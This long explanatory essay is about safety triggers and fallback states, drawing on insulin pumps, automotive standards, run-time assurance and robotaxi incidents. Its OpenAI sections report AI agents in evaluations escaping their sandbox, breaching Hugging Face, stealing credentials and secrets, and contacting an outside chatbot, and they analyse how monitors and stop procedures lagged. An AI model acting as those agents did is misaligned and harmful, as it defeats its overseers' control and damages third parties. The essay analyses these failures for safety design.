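Suppose a model made errors in 5% of cases before release, its operator will tolerate up to 10%, and α is 1%. The alarm goes off when the lower bound exceeds 10%. If the model's real error rate is 20% from the first day, the alarm goes off after about 910 results. At 40%, it goes off after about 74. More refined bounds need fewer results, but larger increases in error still trigger the alarm sooner.

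A model's failure is harder to detect after a long period of good performance, because the earlier successes keep the average error rate low. If the same model handles 10,000 cases at a 5% error rate before the rate rises to 20%, the simple version needs about 9,900 further results to detect the change. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) addresses this by also estimating the error rate backwards from the latest result, and raising an alarm when the forward and backward estimates are incompatible.

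Limiting the chance of a false alarm over a monitor's whole life makes it slower to detect real changes. The usual tests for change instead set a minimum average time between false alarms, and their worst-case delay doesn't grow as they run. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) proves that if the chance of ever having a false alarm must stay below α, any detector must require stronger evidence as time passes. The unavoidable delay grows roughly in line with ln(*t*/α), where *t* is the running time. For a shift of one standard deviation at one reading a second, with α at 1%, the delay is on the order of 26 seconds after an hour and 44 seconds after a year. This seems a small delay to accept where an alarm would take a model out of service altogether, but a robot that can park and resume may not need such a strong guarantee.

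Tracking errors also requires finding out which answers were wrong, and a hospital may not learn for months whether a diagnosis was correct. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) reduces the need for verified answers by combining a few of them with another model's predictions. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses no verified answers and instead checks whether models that fit the training data equally well disagree on the new inputs. It also proves a limit on how often this method raises an alarm when performance has not deteriorated.

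Tests on AI safety systems suggest that false alarms can be a bigger problem than missed detections. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) monitored models that screen text for harmful content while the inputs changed, for instance through paraphrasing. All 800 changed streams eventually set off an alarm, but in 106 cases the alarm came before the change or also went off on an unchanged comparison stream. False-alarm rates ranged from 2% to 10% across the models. The monitor responded about seven steps sooner with a window of 100 inputs than with the other window size tested, but had slightly more false alarms.

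For agents, a useful measure is the share of successful runs that a monitor wrongly flags. *E-valuator* turns a checking model's scores after each step into a sequential test, which kept this share within the chosen limit on every dataset in the study. A competing method stayed within the limit on medical questions but exceeded it on two other datasets, probably because it treated estimated probabilities as exact. Even within a 5% limit, an operator with 1,000 successful runs a day could have 50 false stops.

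### The insulin pump that kept leaving automatic mode

The MiniMed 670G, an insulin pump made by Medtronic, shows how frequent deactivation affects people who depend on a device. US regulators approved it in September 2016. Its Auto Mode uses a glucose sensor to adjust the background supply of insulin, but users still enter their carbohydrates at meals (Lal, Basina and colleagues, 2019, *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System*). Medtronic's *Safe Basal* lists the conditions that interrupt this automatic control.

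| Condition | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Insulin delivery stays at its minimum | 2½ hours |
| Insulin delivery stays at its maximum | 4 hours |
| The sensor sends no data | More than 5 minutes |
| A fingerstick blood test disagrees with the sensor | 35% or more |
| The sensor may be reading too low | No figure given |

When any of these happens, the pump switches to a constant rate based on past deliveries and ignores current sensor readings. If the problem continues for 90 minutes, the pump enters Manual Mode. A pump stuck at maximum delivery can therefore take five and a half hours to leave automatic mode completely. Medtronic's *Exiting Auto Mode* adds that some alarms, such as those for high glucose or blocked insulin flow, end automatic control directly.

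The delivery limits use time as a proxy for a fault. Four hours at maximum delivery may mean that insulin isn't reaching the body or that the sensor reads too high, but it could also follow a large meal. The pump can't tell these cases apart, so the user has to enter a blood test result before automatic control resumes.

In *10-Day structured initiation protocol from multiple daily injection to hybrid closed-loop system*, children using Auto Mode, probably on the 670G, averaged 5.1 exits a week over three months, with 8.4 a week in the first two weeks and 4.2 in the third month. *Modifiable parameters for 670G*, which gives clinical guidance, says users can prevent some exits by responding to the pump's messages, but warns that patients who wear the sensor consistently will still be out of automatic mode 20% to 30% of the time.

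*The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* reports that about a third of the users in Lal and colleagues' study had stopped using automatic control after 12 months. In a study of children and young adults, 30% had stopped within six months, according to Healio's *High discontinuation rate for artificial pancreas among youths with type 1 diabetes* (2020). Cari Berget, who manages research on automated insulin pumps at the Barbara Davis Center for Diabetes, blamed the high workload users perceived. In a conference abstract, Berget put the share who stopped within 12 months at 49%.

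An Australian clinic had better results. *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes* found that only six of 71 children stopped within six months, and four more stopped later. Almost all the children had used a glucose sensor before, which may have helped. But the average share of time in automatic mode fell from 78% after four weeks to 63% after six months.

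Users also gave up for reasons other than exits. *Closed-loop systems* lists sensor errors, too many alarms, and the work of calibration and fingerstick tests. Some of these burdens came from the same checks that triggered the exits, so the studies can't establish how many users left because of the exits themselves.

Any estimate of the harm from a false stop should include the chance that the user abandons the device. *New closed-loop insulin systems* describes a trial in which adolescents were in the target glucose range 67% of the time with the 670G, compared with 60% before, a gain of about 1.7 hours a day. At 5.1 exits a week, a user has about 133 exits in six months. If exits alone had caused 30% of users to quit in that time, each exit would have carried a 0.27% chance of quitting. Each exit would then lose the user an average of about 1.6 hours in the target range over the following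 year. This estimate combines figures from three different groups and overstates the role of exits, but it shows that a false stop can lose the user much more than the minute a blood test takes.

Medtronic's next pump, the 780G, has an adjustable glucose target and gives extra insulin automatically when glucose is high. *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System* reports that 4,120 users spent 94% of the time in automatic mode and averaged 0.9 exits from it a week, 0.4 initiated by the system and 0.5 by the user. MDedge reports 1.3 exits a week in a trial, mostly because the sensor wasn't working. *Glycemic Outcomes During Early Use of the MiniMed™ 780G* reports that users with a newer sensor that needs no calibration averaged 0.1 exits a day and did about one blood test a day or fewer, compared with 3.4 tests a day in the 4,120-person study.

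A randomised trial with 113 participants did not find the harm that would be expected if fewer exits had meant more missed stops. *A comparison of two hybrid closed-loop systems in adolescents and young adults*, an NHS summary of the trial, reports that time with high glucose was three percentage points lower on the successor system than on the 670G, and that dangerously low glucose was no more common. The successor also produced fewer alerts. The trial compared whole systems, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changes to the thresholds. It does suggest that Medtronic reduced both kinds of harm by improving the system, which moving a threshold alone could not have done.

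### False stops in Astra

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warned users in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model's safeguards may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks and work that appears unrelated to cybersecurity. False stops are more likely in long tasks because a monitor has more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flagged one step in 10,000, a ten-step task would have a 0.1% chance of a false stop, and a 10,000-step task would have a 63% chance.

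OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the thresholds of the monitor for unauthorized actions as "conservative", which in context seems to mean that they favour stopping. It also acknowledges that the monitor may miss misbehaviour. The monitor runs alongside the agent and does not approve each action in advance, so harm can occur before it intervenes. The description gives neither a false-stop rate nor a missed-stop rate, so outsiders cannot work out the relative weight the thresholds give to each error.

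The harm from a false stop also depends on how someone uses Astra. In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, users may be able to review a paused action and continue, so a false stop might delay them by only a minute. A task that runs through the API, the interface for other companies' software, stops outright, and hours of work may be lost. If a missed stop is equally harmful in both settings, the API should have a higher threshold because false stops do more harm there. But API tasks may run with nobody watching, which could make missed stops more harmful too and justify keeping the threshold low.

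## Deadlines that start when a safety feature degrades

When a safety feature degrades, a system can avoid some unnecessary stops by deactivating only if the problem outlasts a set time limit, called the *deadline after degradation*. The MiniMed 670G, for example, delivers insulin at a constant rate for up to 90 minutes before entering Manual Mode.

A delay makes sense when stopping is dangerous. Suppose a self-driving car loses a sensor on a motorway. Stopping in its lane carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious crash, and driving on without the sensor carries the same chance per hour. If the car can stop safely at an exit five minutes away, the risk of driving there is about 1 in 120,000, a twelfth of the risk of stopping at once. If the exit were more than an hour away, an immediate stop would be safer.

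A deadline also helps when the feature is likely to recover or a person is likely to take over. If nine in ten sensor dropouts end within five seconds, a five-second deadline prevents nine in ten stops. The system still has to operate safely during those five seconds, using either a backup or information recent enough to trust. If stopping is harmless and recovery is unlikely, waiting only adds risk.

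### The fault-tolerant time interval

ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions in road vehicles, defines the *fault-tolerant time interval* as the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism intervenes. Detection and reaction must both fit within this interval, so it corresponds to *T* in the inequality *t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃ < *T*.

Many vehicles can't reach a safe state that quickly. A car travelling at 130 kilometres per hour needs about nine seconds to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s². It can instead switch to *emergency operation*, a fallback mode that keeps it under control until it reaches a safe state. The standard also limits how long this mode can last, based on how long its risk remains reasonable. The car therefore has one deadline for starting emergency operation and a longer one for ending it.

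*Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues, 2020) describes a BMW system with two channels, each able to drive the car. If one fails, the control units must activate a working fallback within 200 milliseconds, during which a car at 130 kilometres per hour travels about 7 metres. The car must then slow down, and it asks the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't do so within a certain time, the car carries out an emergency manoeuvre such as braking.

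The standard grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. Normal driving in the BMW system has to meet level D, but the fallback only has to meet level B, because slowing down limits the risk. A second failure during the fallback can leave the car without control, which is another reason to keep this period short. The requirements to stay on the planned path in normal operation and to avoid false deactivation are both level D. The driver may not be watching the road, so a sudden deactivation could leave nobody driving.

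### A drone without its obstacle detector

Consider a drone that flies at 12 m/s, detects obstacles up to 40 metres away and brakes at 4 m/s². Its detector fails just after a scan that showed a clear path. An obstacle could be standing just beyond 40 metres, so the drone has to stop within that distance. Braking takes *v*²/2*a* = 144/8 = 18 metres, which leaves 22 metres before braking must begin. For a detection range *d*, the deadline is

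*T* = (*d* − *v*²/2*a*) / *v* = (40 − 18)/12 ≈ 1.8 seconds.

If the monitor waits for three missing scans at ten scans a second, it uses 0.3 of the 1.8 seconds available. A one-second detector restart would fit into the remaining 1.5 seconds, so the drone can try one before it brakes.

| Speed | Braking distance | Time to notice the failure and start braking |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s | 8 metres | 4.0 seconds |
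| 12 m/s | 18 metres | 1.8 seconds |
| 16 m/s | 32 metres | 0.5 seconds |
| 18 m/s | 40.5 metres | None |

At 18 m/s the drone is too fast for its detector even when the detector works. The deadlines in the table also apply only to stationary obstacles. If another drone approaches at 5 m/s, it covers 15 metres while the first brakes from 12 m/s, and the deadline shrinks to 0.4 seconds.

If the drone brakes at 2 m/s² as soon as it detects the failure, it still stops within the 40 metres. It stops 6.3 seconds after the failure, compared with 4.8 seconds if it flies on until the deadline and then brakes hard. Braking early is a better use of the time because the detector has longer to recover before the drone has to stop.

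### Deadlines of hours

Some degradation makes harm more likely without making it imminent. The deadline then depends on how much the hazard rate rises. If it rises from λ₀ to λ₁, running for another *T* hours adds a risk of about (λ₁ − λ₀)*T*. To keep this within a budget *B*,

*T* ≤ *B* / (λ₁ − λ₀).

With a normal rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, a degraded rate of 10⁻⁴ and a budget of 10⁻⁴, the deadline is about one hour.

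The degraded rate is usually the least certain number in the formula, because systems spend little time degraded and so produce little evidence about it. If the true rate were 10⁻³, the deadline should be six minutes, and a one-hour deadline would use ten times the budget. Each new degradation can use up another full budget, as repeated runs can under a fixed limit.

If every brief recovery resets a one-hour clock, a feature with an intermittent fault could be out of action for 59 minutes of every hour without ever reaching the deadline. A safer clock adds up all the degraded time and resets only after a repair or a long period of normal operation.

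### Ten seconds for a driver, ten days for an airline

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which a car steers and controls its speed and the driver may stop watching the road. When the system detects a failure that affects its operation, it must immediately ask the driver to take over, and it keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a manoeuvre to minimise the risk, normally no earlier than 10 seconds after the request, but possibly sooner if the failure is severe.

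The 10 seconds are therefore a minimum that protects the driver from an abrupt handover. A distracted person may need that long to regain control, and the car has to be built to remain safe for those 10 seconds. The regulation originally limited these systems to 60 kilometres per hour, at which a car travels 167 metres in 10 seconds. An amendment raised the limit to 130, at which it travels 361 metres. Braking adds nine seconds, so the fallback has to work for at least 19. At a degraded rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, those 19 seconds add a risk of about 5 in 10 million, or about half a percent of the budget in the one-hour example.

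In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed a broader draft regulation on automated driving, which also covers vehicles without a driver. The draft relies heavily on a safety case, the manufacturer's documented argument that its system is safe enough, so a manufacturer would presumably have to justify the takeover time for its own vehicle. A vehicle without a driver doesn't need a takeover period, but it still needs a limit on how long it may drive in a degraded state.

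Airlines work with much longer deadlines. A *minimum equipment list* states which equipment may be out of order when an aircraft departs, and under what conditions. Most items must be repaired within 3, 10 or 120 calendar days, not counting the day the crew or mechanics found the fault, and some have individual limits. Manufacturers and regulators consider what the remaining equipment can do, how much extra work the crew would have and what would happen if something else failed next. The intervals are standard categories, so they reflect judgement more than a separate calculation for each item.

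Calendar days are easy to check but measure exposure poorly. In 10 days, an aircraft that flies 12 hours a day accumulates 120 flight hours, while one that flies three hours a day accumulates 30. The busier aircraft stays within a budget of 10⁻⁴ only if the missing equipment adds no more than about 8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour to the hazard rate. When the interval ends, the aircraft may not depart until mechanics repair the item. The deadline never shuts anything down in flight, because a stop there would be far more dangerous than the fault.

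| Deadline | Length | Basis for the length |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to a fallback in the BMW system | 200 milliseconds | Time before the failure becomes critical |
| Driver takeover under Regulation 157 | At least 10 seconds | Time a driver needs to regain control |
| Staff decision under OpenAI's August rule | 30 minutes | None given in the announcement |
| Repair under a minimum equipment list | Usually 3, 10 or 120 days | Judgement about the remaining equipment |

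### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI's rule applies when its monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, such as the sandbox that isolates an agent from the internet. The boundary is the safety feature, and an agent that crosses it shows that the boundary has failed. OpenAI aims to send an alert to the safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes after the monitoring detects the activity. The teams then have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity.

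The delays add up as follows.

| Stage | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| From the activity to its detection | No limit in the August rule |
| From detection to the alert | 30 minutes, as a goal |
| From the alert to the decision | 30 minutes |
| From the decision to the actual stop | No limit in the August rule |

An agent could therefore run for an hour after detection without anyone missing a target. OpenAI has since begun to limit the time before detection. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, a reviewing model checks the largest training runs and OpenAI's internal use of Codex at the end of each turn, and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work. The company is moving towards checks no more than 30 minutes apart. If it achieves that and the August limits still apply, the two limits would together allow 90 minutes, plus the time it takes to carry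 out the stop. An agent that takes one action a second could take 5,400 actions in those 90 minutes.

The rule's main strength is that it requires a stop when there is doubt. An earlier alert shows why this matters. On 27 June, a security tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's internal network. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, staff traced the scan to a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym. The agents were using Artifactory, a server that stores software packages, as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. Under the August rule, they would have had to pause the run if the alert had received the highest priority, because their findings confirmed the alert.

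The rule's main weakness is that it relies on people to carry it out. If nobody answers the page, the agent keeps running after the 30 minutes pass. In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that it was working on a way to terminate evaluations automatically if the paged staff did not respond within a short time. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, gives "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues" as the end goal. OpenAI's monitors for customers' use of Astra can stop a task automatically, but under the August rule, staff still had to stop the agents in OpenAI's own research, which had caused the July incident.

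### The 30 minutes against the July timeline

OpenAI's technical report includes a timeline that shows how much the agents did in half an hour. All times are in UTC.

| Start | Later event | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June, 20:15: agents obtain administrator access to Artifactory | 20:37: they have created two administrator accounts | 22 minutes |
| 8 July, 00:06: agents reach the internet from the rebuilt Artifactory | 11 July, 04:38: they first extract secrets from Hugging Face | 76½ hours |
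| 11 July, 04:35: agents upload the file that will expose those secrets | 05:04: the stolen credentials are on the agents' message board | 29 minutes |
| 19 July, 12:03: OpenAI's security tool raises an alert | 14:43: agents read 956 secrets in OpenAI's cloud | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| 19 July, 12:03: the same alert | 17:37: staff begin stopping the evaluation runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |

On 19 July, the 30-minute rule would have required a pause by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets and about five hours before staff began to stop the runs. But staff would also have needed to know what to pause, and the alert concerned unusual use of Artifactory's credentials, which they linked to ExploitGym only later. OpenAI is developing tools to find and halt evaluations by workload, agent or task. Without such tools, staff may be unable to meet a deadline for pausing.

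By 19 July it was too late to protect Hugging Face, whose systems the agents had breached eight days earlier. Shortening the 30-minute period would not have helped, because the alert that started it came so late. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors did not run on these evaluations. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all internal deployments that use tools.

The company also replayed the recorded activity with its new safeguards. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Allowing staff another 30 minutes would have put the pause about an hour after the escape and more than a day before the breach. The agents first reached the internet 76 hours before the breach,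 so the escape in this comparison was probably a later one, on the night of 9 July.

The replay is encouraging but probably overstates how well the monitor works. OpenAI wrote that it used hindsight from the investigation to make its monitor better at recognising these kinds of behaviour. A monitor may do worse on an attack its developers haven't already studied.

Success would also have depended on catching the agents early. If the first alarm had come from the attack on Hugging Face itself, an hour would have been too long to prevent the agents from sharing the stolen credentials. They did so 29 minutes after uploading the file, before even the staff's half hour would have run out. Stopping the agents after an hour could still have limited the damage, since they did not run their first command on Hugging Face's servers until 16:07, more than 11 hours after the upload.

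### The stop that didn't happen

On 20 September, an agent in a training run used a gap in network filtering to contact an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown that should have followed failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually, up to 2 hours and 48 minutes after the breach. Under the August rule, staff should have paused the run within about 45 minutes of the breach unless they could show that the alert was false.

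Most of that delay came after the alert, so faster detection could have saved only a few minutes. The incident also shows that acknowledging an alert shouldn't stop the countdown, since a person can acknowledge an alert without resolving it. The countdown should continue until staff have paused the activity or established that the alert is false, and the shutdown should work even if they do nothing.

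OpenAI announced Control Room in November to address slow stops. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each research job has an identity number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission to continue. A monitoring system can order Control Room to end a job, but the model may take up to 35 seconds to stop producing output for it because the software stores recent permissions to reduce the number of checks. The stored permission works like a short lease in Gray and Cheriton's scheme.

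The 35 seconds cover only the last stage, which had no limit in August. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds start when Control Room receives the instruction to stop, so detection and the decision to stop take additional time. If the monitor gives the instruction, the total no longer includes the staff's 30 minutes. If it pages staff and waits for them, the agent can still run for half an hour before a 35-second stop. CIOL adds that OpenAI has not published independent test results or the number of jobs that Control Room has ended because of false alerts.

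There is a good case for pausing a training run as soon as a highest-priority alert arrives and using the half hour to investigate. In July, half an hour was long enough for the agents to steal credentials and share them. A drone or a car needs time to stop safely, but a training run can usually be delayed, and a broken security boundary is unlikely to repair itself. If false alerts paused a run ten times a month for 30 minutes each, the run would lose five hours out of about 720, or 0.7% of its time. The loss would be larger if restarting took hours or if the monitor raised false alerts every day, and OpenAI hasn't published figures on either.

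## What the system does when the trigger fires

The safe state depends on the machine. Switching off a lawnmower makes it safe within seconds, but switching off an aeroplane's engines in flight creates a new danger. A car or a helicopter can come to rest somewhere safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) explains that an aeroplane can't stop in the air, so its fallback may be to circle at a safe height, and that a spacecraft may move to an orbit that stays clear of other objects. The machine also has to reach its safe state using whatever still works after the fault.

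### Fail-safe, fail-degraded and fail-operational

Engineers have used the terms "fail-operational", "fail-degraded" and "fail-safe" inconsistently. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2022) defines them by whether the system keeps performing its function after a fault, and how well. All three require a safe state.

| Term | What the system does after a fault | Example |
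|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | Performs its function at the full required level | Electronic steering loses one of two motors, and the other can steer the car alone |
| Fail-degraded | Performs its function at a reduced level | An engine's "limp-home" mode lets the driver finish the trip at lower speed |
| Fail-safe | Stops performing its function and moves to a defined condition | A faulty steering motor stops applying force, so the other can steer freely |

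A system that can't maintain a safe state is *fail-unsafe*. Which label applies depends on the combination of faults. The steering in the table is fail-operational if one motor fails, but fail-unsafe if both fail while the car is moving. The motor that stops applying force is fail-safe only because another motor can take over.

Road-vehicle standards also use the term *minimal risk condition* for the state a vehicle reaches when it can't complete its trip. Stolte and colleagues point out that this condition isn't necessarily safe. The term covers whatever state the car's safety mechanisms bring it to, and a car stopped in a motorway lane may still pose an unacceptable risk.

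A car that must keep driving after losing a sensor may need more backup equipment than one that only has to stop, so *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (Ferreira and Fallahi, 2026) treats the response to a fault as a design choice. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (Fu, Groote and colleagues, 2020) combines several fallbacks. One channel drives the car with simpler software and fewer sensors. The simplest emergency channel stops the vehicle without using any sensors, so it works even if every camera is blind, but it can't choose where to stop.

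### Run-time assurance

Engineers often can't prove that a complex controller, such as a neural network, will always act safely. *Run-time assurance* lets them use it anyway by adding a monitor and a simple backup controller that they can verify. The complex controller runs the machine until the monitor detects that harm may soon become unavoidable, and then the backup takes over. The verification covers the backup and the switching logic, so engineers don't have to repeat it each time they update the complex controller.

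The monitor has to distinguish recoverable states from those where harm merely hasn't happened yet. A car one metre from a wall and heading towards it at 100 kilometres per hour hasn't hit anything, but no braking system can stop it in time. Let *R* be the set of recoverable states, from which the backup can reach the safe state without causing harm on the way.

Suppose the monitor checks the state *x* and lets the complex controller continue. If the next check fails, the backup gains control only after the interval between checks plus the time the switch takes. Call this total τ, and let Reach(*x*, τ) be every state the system could pass through during that time, whatever the complex controller does. The monitor may let the controller continue only if

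Reach(*x*, τ) ⊆ *R*,

which means that every one of those states is recoverable. If even one is not, the controller might take the system there before the backup can act, so the monitor must switch now. Switching now is still early enough, because the previous check covered every state the system could reach before the backup gains control. The same reasoning applies at each later check, provided the system passed the test when it started.

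### What a late threshold does

Consider a car that drives towards a wall at speed *v*. Its backup brakes at *b*, but a faulty controller could accelerate at up to *a* until the backup takes over. In that time the car covers *v*τ + ½*a*τ² and reaches a speed of *v* + *a*τ. The backup then needs (*v* + *a*τ)²/2*b* to stop, so it must take over when the distance to the wall falls to

*d* = *v*τ + ½*a*τ² + (*v* + *a*τ)²/2*b*.

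At 10 m/s, with *a* = 3 m/s², *b* = 5 m/s² and τ = 0.5 seconds, this comes to 5 + 0.375 + 13.225 = 18.6 metres. An engineer who considered only the braking distance from 10 m/s would set the threshold at 10 metres.

| Threshold distance | Worst-case speed at the wall |
|---|---|
| 18.6 metres | 0 |
| 15 metres | 6.0 m/s |
| 10 metres | 9.3 m/s |
| 5 metres | 11.4 m/s, before the backup takes over |

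The backup works as designed with the 10-metre threshold, but the car still hits the wall at nearly its original speed. If the threshold is 5 metres, the backup never acts.

The 18.6 metres allow for the worst command the controller could give. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a similar approach, which shrinks the recoverable region by the furthest the state can move in one time step. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) instead predicts the next state from the controller's actual command and switches if that state is outside the safe region. If the controller in the example commands the car to hold its speed, the car needs 15 metres instead of 18.6. This method causes fewer unnecessary takeovers, but it depends on correctly predicting how the car will respond.

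For complex machines, finding *R* in advance may be impractical. The monitor can instead simulate the backup's manoeuvre from the predicted next state and check that it ends safely. Small errors in the model matter more as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer. A system can also store the last manoeuvre that passed the check and use it if a new calculation takes too long. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) mentions this approach in its review of earlier designs.

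The backup cannot take over if a common-cause failure stops it along with the complex controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee holds only if the backup and the switching logic run correctly in every control cycle, so neither should share an operating system with the complex controller.

### A collision-avoidance system that puts avoiding collisions last

In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness during a hard turn in an F-16 over Arizona. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds while his instructor called three times for him to recover. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive.

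Auto GCAS is a form of run-time assurance in which the complex controller is a human pilot. It predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and starts that manoeuvre when the path, with a safety margin, would meet the terrain. Its developers ranked its main requirements in this order:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not interfere.
3. Prevent collisions.

The priorities are in this order because a sudden pull-up can itself cause an accident. For example, the system must not start one when the aircraft is attached to a tanker during aerial refuelling or is flying too slowly. It must also stay inactive during landings, so that it doesn't interfere when the pilot is flying towards the ground on purpose. Hobbs and colleagues report that this ranking was critical to pilots' acceptance of the system. One pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off.

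The developers had to decide how late a recovery should begin so that pilots would not consider it a nuisance. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the developers concluded that a recovery should begin less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment it could still succeed, which the switching condition sets. In the Arizona dive, 1.5 seconds corresponded to at least 1,350 feet of descent. Errors in the terrain map, the aircraft's position and the predicted manoeuvre all have to fit within that margin. If they don't, the system will either annoy pilots or sometimes act too late.

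### Protection that disables itself

If a subsystem that Auto GCAS relies on fails, the system enters a failed mode and must not start a recovery. Otherwise, a faulty navigation unit could wrongly indicate that the aircraft was upside down, and the system might roll it over and pull it into the ground. The system leaves the failed mode once the fault has gone.

The rule also removes the protection when the pilot may need it more. A pilot who loses navigation data in cloud may become disoriented, which raises the chance of flying into the ground. The aircraft then depends on the pilot noticing that the protection is off and flying more cautiously.

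The rule's value depends on how often the protection would help or harm while the subsystem is broken. Suppose an aircraft needs rescuing once in 100,000 flight hours. Suppose also that, with a failed navigation unit, the protection makes a wrong manoeuvre once in 1,000 hours, and one in 20 of these causes a crash. Leaving it on would then cause one crash in 20,000 hours and prevent at most one in 100,000, so disabling it is right.

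The answer can change when an unproven autonomous controller replaces the pilot. If that controller needs rescuing once in 1,000 hours, the protection is worth keeping as long as it still works in more than one rescue in 20. But neither keeping it nor turning it off is a good option, because the aircraft has lost a safety feature its safety argument depends on. It should climb well above the terrain and end the flight.

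### Cruise, October 2023: pulling over

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

Cruise designed its cars to move out of traffic after some collisions and to stay in place after others. According to the recall report Cruise filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the car's software misclassified the crash as a side impact and therefore commanded the car to pull over. A technical review in the law firm Quinn Emanuel's investigation report, which Cruise commissioned and the firm published in January 2024, found that a side camera captured the woman's feet and lower legs throughout,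 but that the software did not track her after the impact.

Pulling over usually lowers the risk of a second crash, but the car must be able to detect what is around and underneath it. The collision here was evidence that it might not be able to. A safer rule would keep the car still after any collision unless its sensors confirm that nobody is near the wheels. The car would then block traffic more often and sometimes risk being hit from behind, but at city speeds that risk is usually easier to accept than the risk of moving without that confirmation.

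The recall covered 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay stopped after a crash like this one. Cruise estimated that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and Cruise paused its driverless operations nationwide two days later. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

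### Waymo, December 2025: stopping to ask

Stopping and waiting for help caused a different kind of harm on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis normally treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also ask a remote worker to confirm its choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited in the road for an answer and added to the congestion.

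Waymo later gave regulators figures on the stoppages. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) presents those figures alongside the city's own records.

| Measure | Number |
|---|---|
| Waymo cars in the outage area, noon to 11 p.m. | 829 |
| Stoppages longer than two minutes | 1,593 |
| Stoppages that ended without someone retrieving the car | 96% |
| Incidents involving autonomous vehicles reported to the city, 2 p.m. to midnight | 42, compared with 6 the previous Saturday |
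| Emergency dispatchers' calls to Waymo's hotline | 31, lasting 2 hours 36 minutes in total |

The remaining 4% of stoppages amount to about 64 cars that may have needed someone to move them. One stopped Waymo blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a working fire, and a dispatcher who called Waymo to have the car moved was still on hold at least eight minutes later. A third blocked firefighters at the substation. SFMTA cautions that its records cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the outage. Some of the two-minute stoppages may have been ordinary traffic jams.

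It was reasonable for each car to stop and request a check, but the cars shared a limited number of remote workers. Suppose that 800 cars each need a 30-second check after every 10 minutes of driving, and 30 workers handle the requests. The workers can complete 60 checks a minute, so each car gets one every 13.3 minutes on average and spends 3.3 of those minutes stopped. At any moment, about 200 cars are stopped in the road. If the cars need a check after every five minutes of driving, that number rises to about 500. On a normal day, with one request per car per hour, seven workers would be enough, so normal operation would not reveal the problem.

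Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the disruption looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. The distinction matters less for the design of the trigger, because a fallback that relies on people needs enough of them to handle simultaneous requests from every car. A car could also have a second fallback for when no answer arrives, such as driving slowly through the junction or parking at the nearest kerb.

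Waymo paused its service at 5:55 p.m. and told its cars to pull over and park before they returned to their depots in waves. But the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., so ending the service did not clear the streets immediately. Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford Law School, noted in an analysis that some robotaxis also blocked others. Clearing such a jam may require moving the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if each car or remote worker deals with one vehicle at a time.

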